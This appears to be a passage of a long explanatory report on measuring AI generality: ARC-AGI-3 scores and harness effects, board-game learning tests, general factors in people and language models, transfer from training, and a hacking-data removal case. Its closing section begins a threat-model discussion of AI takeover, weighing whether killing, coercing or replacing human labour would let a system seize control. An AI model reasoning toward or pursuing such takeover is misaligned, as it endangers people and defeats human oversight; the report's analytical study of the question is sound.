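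### Adding up every environment

Another approach is to judge a system by its performance across a vast range of tasks, so that success at one can't carry the total. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for this in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that gives rewards and that a computer could simulate. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent $\pi$ can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight in the sum. The same agent faces all of these environments without being told which one it is in, so it can't do well in many of them unless it learns.

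Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play then adds at most $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, to an agent's total score. An agent that learned which of two buttons gives a reward, in an environment with a 10-bit description, could add almost 0.001 to its score. Legg and Hutter used Deep Blue as an example of a system that plays chess superbly but has very little intelligence on this measure.

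The measure also gives oddly little weight to most of what people care about, because that is complicated too. Curing a disease would add a negligible amount to a system's score, while pressing a button would add a lot. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Someone could design a contrived language that describes chess in one bit, and a chess champion would then score very well. Like Chollet's formula, this one is impossible to calculate, and it is more useful as a definition of breadth than as a test.

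### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some people doubt that a broad learner is possible at all because of results known as the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, if four inputs each have an output of 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to assign the outputs. Suppose a learner sees that the first three outputs are all 1 and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 assignments fit what it has seen, one ending in 1 and the other in 0, so expecting the pattern to continue is right no more often than expecting it to break. The same is true whatever the first three outputs are, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average across the 16 assignments.

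David Wolpert proved a general version of this for learning. In 1997 he and William Macready proved the counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible problems, any two search methods find equally good solutions after the same number of new attempts.

These averages give equal weight to every conceivable problem, and almost all of those problems have no pattern. Fewer than one in 500,000 lists of zeros and ones has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the list itself. In the world people live in, however, objects usually stay where someone left them, and what worked yesterday tends to work today. A learner that assumes such regularities can succeed at a great many real tasks, though it will do poorly on noise that nobody needs to predict. So the theorems show that every learner depends on assumptions, but not that each real task needs a different learner.

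In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems. They argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. This is a separate argument about resources, since the theorems hold even for learners with unlimited energy. It is right about infinitely many unrelated tasks. For a finite set of real tasks, the energy needed to learn them all depends on how much they have in common. For example, someone who has learned to read can use that skill to study both law and medicine.

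### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also argue that human intelligence isn't general. They say evolution fitted people to survive in the physical world, which is why walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard, even though chess is much easier for computers. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary chess program plays better. On this view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots, and a critic who faults a chess machine for lacking general intelligence is holding it to a standard that its human opponent also fails to meet.

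Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

People can indeed learn to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but that is mostly because nearly all of them have no pattern for any learner to find. Among problems that do have a pattern, people have learned calculus, aviation and chess itself, none of which evolution prepared them for. The remaining disagreement is about how well someone must perform a task to count as having learned it. Most people can learn to play an enjoyable game of chess within weeks, though nobody can learn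 to beat the best machine.

The dispute over generality makes little difference to what victory shows. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace generality with adaptability, which covers how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. They propose that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. Adaptability is close to Chollet's measure, although they criticize him for using the word "general". Carlsen is far ahead of Deep Blue by either standard, because Deep Blue could not learn another game at all.

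### Games without instructions

Chollet's essay also introduced a test of learning, designed to limit how much prior knowledge or training can raise a score. Each puzzle in the original version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what nearly everyone knows about things like objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests. Each puzzle in the harder second version was solved by at least two members of the public.

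Developers still found ways to improve their systems' skill through practice. The winners of the foundation's 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach 24% on the second version.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a set of legal actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Nobody tells the player which cells form an object, what the actions do, or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers can't prepare a system for them.

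A high score requires finishing the games efficiently. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. This brings the score closer to Chollet's definition, because extra actions are extra experience. People can solve all of the games, but they don't all do it efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

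At launch, the best score among leading AI models was 0.51%. ARC Prize then examined 160 game runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize traced both models' scores of under 1% to three recurring kinds of mistake.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks that had been open for decades. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed an ideal example of great skill combined with poor learning, since it had found a proof before any mathematician but couldn't work out a simple game.

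### A test that erased the player's reasoning

Much of the trouble came from the software that connected the model to the games. Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write out private reasoning before they act. OpenAI found that the official set-up discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also began dropping the oldest part.

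OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes: it kept the model's reasoning, and it used *compaction* instead of deleting old material. In compaction, the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up.

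Zeng and colleagues changed more with a set-up called Schema, in which the model writes a program that reproduces the game's rules, tests it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way, with no further training. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game on which the model scored below 80, and kept the better result.

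The gap persisted as models improved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives two scores for the model on games that aren't public. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which preserved its reasoning between actions and used compaction. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, but it scored only 70.3% in the standard set-up.

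| Month (2026) | Model | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Standard | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, with compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
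| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Not stated | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Not stated | 100% |

A low score is evidence that a system lacks an ability only if a system with the ability would probably have scored higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance a model can learn such games, and that a model without the ability always fails. If a capable model would fail 5% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 5%. If the set-up loses so much of the model's reasoning that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 38%. ARC Prize's analysis of mistakes may well have described accurately what the models did, but it couldn't show what they would have done with their reasoning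 intact.

ARC Prize reasonably chose a generic standard set-up to make models' shortcomings more visible and comparisons between them fairer. The designer of an elaborate set-up can also supply part of the ability being tested. Schema does this to some extent, because people decided that the model should work like a physicist, with explicit hypotheses and tests. Letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it much less outside help, because this only prevents it from losing its train of thought. OpenAI's models also keep that reasoning in training and ordinary use.

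The standard set-up does measure how well a model writes notes for a later version of itself that will remember nothing else. A model that is better at this isn't necessarily better at the other abilities. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't separate the set-ups, lists GPT-6.2 ahead, with 100% to Claude's 97.72%.

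In the same table, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original puzzles but 2.55% on the games in November. It may be good at puzzles but bad at learning through action, which would be a clear case of skill without learning ability. But given what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be unwise to conclude this before testing Inkling 2 Small with another set-up.

### What a perfect score shows

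By the test's measure, GPT-6 Astra learns this kind of task at least as efficiently as people do. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track what was happening and plan its next moves. No engineer had written an evaluation function for these games, and the model didn't play millions of rounds of each one first.

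However, that measure leaves out much of Chollet's denominator. It counts the actions taken during the test but not what the model absorbed beforehand, which for a large language model is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Developers may also have trained it on many similar games. Human players bring a lifetime of experience too, and the restriction to basic knowledge is meant to make the two sides comparable, but it can't make them equal. The score also leaves out reasoning. A model can write pages of it before each move, and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost nearly $19,000.

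Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, called the result impressive but denied that it proved general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown is how robustly the model can build such rules, and he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The games, by contrast, proceed in turns and always have a solution.

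A smaller system shows how little practice this kind of learning needs once the prior knowledge is in place. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from a freely available language model that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Playing a game doesn't change its network, whereas AlphaZero learned entirely by changing its network. The system scored 75.56% in nine hours.

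### Getting better with practice

Most jobs take longer to learn than a puzzle game, and people get better at them over weeks or years. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models for this kind of improvement with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the opening section. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only their last few playthroughs would count.

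Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes three leading models whose scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs. All scored far below an expert who had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher, as their ability to learn from practice had not improved.

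The details suggest why. Players lose cards through "fatigue", and the in-game day ends when the cards run out. An expert incurs about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play incurs 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both incurred 2.1. The models also tried few of the starting decks, although they had plenty of unscored playthroughs to experiment with and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later, more explicit guide helped more. Epoch AI warned that a better set-up might bring out more ability, as one did for ARC-AGI-3 the same month.

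To separate learning from skill, Epoch AI then began comparing two kinds of run. In the first, a model has eight practice playthroughs and two that are scored. In the second, it has only the two scored playthroughs. Its learning score is its best scored result with practice minus its best without. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that these scores were around zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three.

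GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page for one of the test's researchers. The card let it avoid most of the planning that the game normally requires. Earlier models had used the card without realizing its potential, and the best human player had found the same trick, so discovering it was an achievement. But a perfect score obtained this way is little evidence of how well the model plays the rest of the game. Epoch AI banned the card and now finds that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

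It is still unclear whether AI models learn from practice as well as people do. Thirteen people completed the human version of the experiment. Epoch AI measured their improvement from their first two playthroughs to their last two, because nobody can erase a person's memory and start again. The first playthroughs didn't count toward the players' scores, so this measurement may exaggerate how much they learned. The auditors found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI didn't make the models reorganize their notes because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

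AI agents also improve outside board games. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives AI agents 134 realistic tasks and lets them work on each for at least 12 hours. Agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months across model generations. Their average performance follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of time, so the gains from further practice eventually shrink. Epoch AI similarly found that extending its runs from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference.

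## Does strength in one domain carry over to others?

Deep Blue could only play chess, while recent language models can write software, prove theorems and work out unfamiliar games. How much a win in one domain reveals about ability in others therefore depends on the system. Two questions are also easy to confuse here. One is whether individuals who are good at one task tend to be good at others. The other is whether training at one task improves performance at others, which psychologists call *transfer*.

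Strength in one domain can be evidence of strength in another even if training in the first doesn't improve the second. Taller children tend to read better because they tend to be older, so a child's height is some evidence of how well the child reads, but practicing reading won't make a child taller. Similarly, chess champions could be cleverer than other people on average even if playing chess made nobody cleverer.

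### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others. A *correlation* measures the strength of such a tendency. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they have no such relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Here are some invented correlations among four tests:

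| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, now known as the general factor or *g*, produces this pattern. Suppose *g* correlates at 0.8 with the vocabulary test, 0.7 with arithmetic, 0.6 with puzzles and 0.5 with memory, and the tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their correlations with *g*, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The same rule gives all the other correlations in the table.

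Principal component analysis measures how dominant such a factor is. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among people. In this example, the best sum captures 57% of the variation (the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, 2.27, divided by the number of tests). Four uncorrelated tests would give 25%, and four perfectly correlated tests would give 100%. For real tests of people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The choice of tests matters little, since general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

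Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor, *g*. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. But a general factor can also appear without any general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use. If there are 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, and their correlation will be about 25/50, or 0.5. On this account, improving a single ability would not make a person better at everything.

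### Chess players

Chess skill correlates only weakly with other mental abilities. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. Chess skill's correlations with fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed ranged from 0.22 to 0.25 and averaged 0.24.

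Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is about 6%. A player two standard deviations above the average chess player is better than about 98% of chess players. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, and is 15 points on most IQ tests.) If the relationship is roughly linear, we should expect this player to be about half a standard deviation above the average chess player in those other abilities, or around 7 IQ points. We learn about as much from knowing only that someone plays chess, since Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reported that chess players' overall cognitive ability is half a standard deviation above that of people who don't play.

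The relationship may be weaker still among strong players. Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning of 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. Perhaps experts rely less on reasoning and more on what they have learned about chess. But the ranked players were also closer together in skill, which lowers a correlation, and they were mostly adults, while the unranked players were mostly children. The results for full IQ tests are even less clear. There were only six, and their average correlation with chess skill was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without one small group of elite players, the average was 0.24.

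So even among people, beating a strong chess player is modest evidence of being clever at other things.

### Practice at chess, music and memory

Sala and Gobet also asked whether learning chess or music makes children better at anything else, such as mathematics, reading or intelligence tests. Experiments on this question compare children who receive the training with a control group, which either carries on as usual (a passive control) or does some other engaging activity (an active control). An active control matters because children may do better on a test simply from being excited about something new or expecting to improve.

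The table shows the average benefit in standard deviations. Sala and Gobet included a third kind of training, which exercises working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it.

| Training | All studies | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

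Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with active control groups. This is near transfer, which occurs between similar tasks. Far transfer occurs between tasks with little in common, such as chess and algebra, and most of that benefit disappears when studies use active control groups.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses covering nearly 22,000 participants, including older adults and people who trained with video games. After correction for placebo effects and for publication bias, which arises because journals prefer positive results, the average far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike those trained) was zero, regardless of the kind of training or who received it. The typical experiment had about 20 people in each group, enough to reliably detect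 an effect of 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a more plausible effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group, so many of the early successes were probably flukes.

Whether music training improves other skills remains in dispute. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of a later study by Sala and Gobet, found a significant benefit. It criticizes them for leaving out near-transfer results for some studies but not others.

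The usual explanation for the lack of far transfer comes from Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who proposed in 1901 that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two have elements in common. Chess masters have memorized tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, knowledge that is useless outside chess. The theory does allow some skills to have wide benefits. For example, learning to read helps with nearly every school subject because nearly all of them involve reading. Sala and Gobet conclude that clever people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it, which would produce the correlation between chess skill and intelligence without any far transfer.

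### Why machines may be different

Everyone in these studies had the same basic kind of brain. Illness or bad schooling can harm many of a person's abilities at once, and whatever helps someone learn one subject quickly may help with others. A chess program's skill at chess has no such link to other abilities.

The correlation between two abilities depends on the population. In a collection of 50 chess programs and 50 translation programs, chess and translation ability would have a strong negative correlation, because each program can do only one of them. Winning at chess is slight evidence that a person could also learn to translate well, but it would show that a program from this collection can't translate at all.

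Language models are a population with more in common. Most have similar architectures, and their developers train them on overlapping text. Researchers can measure whether the models have a general factor.

### The general factor in language models

The same method can be applied to language models by treating the models as test takers and benchmarks as tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the three factors fit the data less well than social scientists usually require. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small number of models.

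In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores on 12 benchmarks. They called it general achievement, not general intelligence, because the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three components and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks.

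One dimension also dominates in more recent analyses. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark counted positively toward it. In Krakauer's analysis, the first component captured 90%, but the data included only 19 models and five benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding.

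Models improve with release date, as children improve with age, and this alone can make scores in different domains correlate. The 90% therefore doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people. Suppose four old models each score 10 or 30 at coding and 10 or 30 at history, with one model for each combination, and four new models follow the same pattern with scores of 70 and 90. Coding and history scores are uncorrelated within each generation, but their correlation across all eight models is 0.9.

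Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warned that gaps between release dates inflate these correlations, because some benchmarks include models from 2019 through 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

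Size and training data could have a similar effect. A larger model trained on more of the internet will know more about chemistry, law and cooking, even if knowledge of one doesn't help with the others. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network) accounted for only 25% of the variation in the general factor. But the parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model learned from or how good the text was. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers will look at and can work on all of them at once.

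If so, the factor might weaken once developers began to specialize. Krakauer found some evidence of this. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. A second dimension seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall. However, the 64% figure is based on only four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

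Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of the time, which scored high on this component, were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks and that work had done little to improve the other abilities.

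Someone who only wants to guess what an existing model can do may not care which explanation is right. But if the link between abilities is contingent, a system trained for a single purpose could become superhuman at it without getting better at anything else. To find out whether it is, researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on others.

### Training a model on one subject

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models strong at mathematics and found that most had not become correspondingly better at other things. The training method seemed to make the difference, so they took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it further on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own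 solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

The table gives scores in percent. Huan and colleagues made two imitation-trained versions, and the table shows results for the one that was better at mathematics.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
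| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation made it worse at coding, following instructions and conversation. After reinforcement learning it was better at everything in the table, although it had practiced only mathematics. This looks like a kind of far transfer that psychologists have failed to find in people.

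These results call for caution because the planning score rose more than sixfold under both methods, and mathematics problems seem unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. The original model had learned to continue text, not to answer questions. It may already have been able to plan, and the mathematics training may have taught it to reason before answering and to give its answer in a usable form. This would resemble the placebo effect in the studies of children. An active control group for a language model might be a copy that practices another subject in the same format.

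Huan and colleagues' analysis of the model's outputs is consistent with this. Reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, and on mathematics problems it mostly changed logical words such as "but" and "so". Mathematics, coding and science all involve working through a problem step by step and noticing when a step is wrong, so the common-elements theory would predict transfer from mathematics to the other two.

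Even games can provide this kind of practice. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple visual games improved a model's answers to questions about mathematics and other academic subjects. The choice of instructions and rewards made a considerable difference. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent trained on Minesweeper learned FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, with no further change to its network, and the same worked in reverse. By contrast, in an experiment that Sala and Gobet describe, people trained on one of four action video games improved only at the abilities that their own game exercised.

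People may have less to gain. A child who takes up chess has already spent years solving problems of all kinds, whereas a model trained only on internet text has had almost no practice at applying what it has learned. AlphaZero, at the opposite extreme, had no other abilities for chess training to bring out.

### A model with fewer lessons in hacking

The Chinese company Moonshot ran the opposite comparison when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It wanted to publish the model without making powerful hacking tools available to everyone, so it removed material about cyberattacks. According to the Ukrainian report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), this material was cut from both the text the model learned from and the tasks it practiced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from a test of exploiting real software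 flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the version without it solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

The full training therefore added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score. Training without the hacking material still added 47.7 points, or 83% of that gain, so most of the improvement must have come from other training. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. Like a good programmer, an attacker has to read code, work out what it will do in unusual conditions and try things until one works.

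This makes it a case of fairly near transfer. K3.1 Pro also started with some hacking ability, because it builds on K3, which already had some. And the cuts had a larger effect than the fall from 90.5% to 81% suggests, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Still, Moonshot tried to leave hacking out of a broadly capable model, and the model ended up with most of that dangerous ability anyway. A developer who had never thought about hacking would presumably have produced a model with that ability too.

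### Abilities at different heights

A general factor compares models with one another, not with people. A model can score high on it and still be much better at some tasks than at others, or far below the human level at some. Suppose three models score 90, 95 and 99 on an algebra test and 20, 30 and 38 at counting objects in pictures. The correlation between the two tests is perfect, yet all three models are excellent at algebra and terrible at counting.

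*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) made that comparison with 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The set has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least one leading model got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so their results, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on simple games, don't depend on surrounding software.

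The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got all four questions in a group right on all four tries, and the same five averaged 85.8%. If each of those 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

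On the original questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full set. So the exam shows that different tasks are hard for people and models, not that leading models are worse than people at easy tasks overall. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest areas but were especially easy for people.

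Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail, which probably exaggerates this contrast. But other evidence also suggests that the models' strength in reasoning doesn't carry over to vision. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to reason, the share of groups it got entirely right fell by 42.4 percentage points in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but by only 3.1 points in vision.

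Many of the failures were slips. When the 12 best models made mistakes in a group of four questions, they usually missed only one. A model that miscounts the mugs in one picture can usually count them in a similar one, so a single error is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The gap is also closing. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 90.2% of the vision groups entirely right, against 98.3% in mathematics.

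### How training changes the meaning of a win

How much to infer from a victory depends on what else the winner learned. If a system trained only on chess, a superhuman chess score is evidence only about chess. The correlations between abilities found in humans and across language models don't apply to such a system. Neither do the results of the experiments with mathematics and games, because those models had already trained on a vast amount of text.

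For a broadly trained model, a win in one domain is evidence of strength in others. If a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on one benchmark, Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 means we should expect it to score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on a benchmark from a different category, compared with about half a standard deviation for the chess player. Release dates inflate the correlation, so this estimate is too high if the models are all of a similar age. The estimate also compares the model only with other models. Whether it matches people at the second task depends on how well models in general do that task, and they do very well at logical deduction but less well at counting things in a picture.

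A developer could also take a broadly trained model and specialize it for one contest. After Huan and colleagues trained a model to imitate mathematics solutions, its mathematics score nearly doubled, but its score for following instructions fell by more than a third. Someone who saw only the mathematics score would have overestimated the model's other abilities.

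## Is the capacity to take control from humanity a narrow ability?

*Takeover capacity* is the ability to take control of the world from humanity and keep it despite human resistance. A program can win at chess with one ability because chess tests only one, but a struggle for control of the world would have no fixed rules, and people could resist with armies, courts, banks, laboratories and AI systems of their own. Some people think a system would need nearly the full range of human abilities to take over. Others think that overwhelming strength in a few areas, or great numbers and speed, could be enough even if the system remained worse than people at much else.

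Nobody has observed a machine take control from humanity, so the evidence comes from analogies with other species, arguments about what a takeover would require, and tests of some of the abilities involved.

### Killing people and controlling them

Malaria killed an estimated 634,000 people in 2025, according to a World Health Organization release on allAfrica (2026). The parasite that causes it is a single cell with no brain, and the mosquitoes that spread it have very small brains. Killing on a large scale therefore doesn't require general intelligence, or even life, since a large enough asteroid could kill everyone.

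Malaria even adapts to human efforts to stop it. Parasites that survive a drug leave more descendants, so resistance to the drug spreads. Cases rose from 59 to 64.2 per 1,000 people at risk between 2015 and 2025 (Santhosh, 2026, *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*). But malaria doesn't control anything. In 2025 the WHO certified Georgia, Suriname and East Timor as free of the disease, which brought the total to 47 countries and one territory. The parasite could not anticipate these countries' campaigns, bargain with their governments, or get anyone to work for it.

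A machine with a single destructive ability might cause a catastrophe in much the same way. But if it depended on people to maintain its computers and generate its electricity, it would stop running soon after they died. On one view of AI takeover, killing people would be easier than replacing their labor in mines, factories and power stations. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the arrival of self-sufficient AI "all depends on humanoid robots". A system that left people alive to do this work would need some way to persuade, pay or coerce them.

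### Leopards, chimpanzees and people

People control the future of chimpanzees, but chimpanzees have no such control over leopards. Grace (2022) pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants don't rule gnats either.

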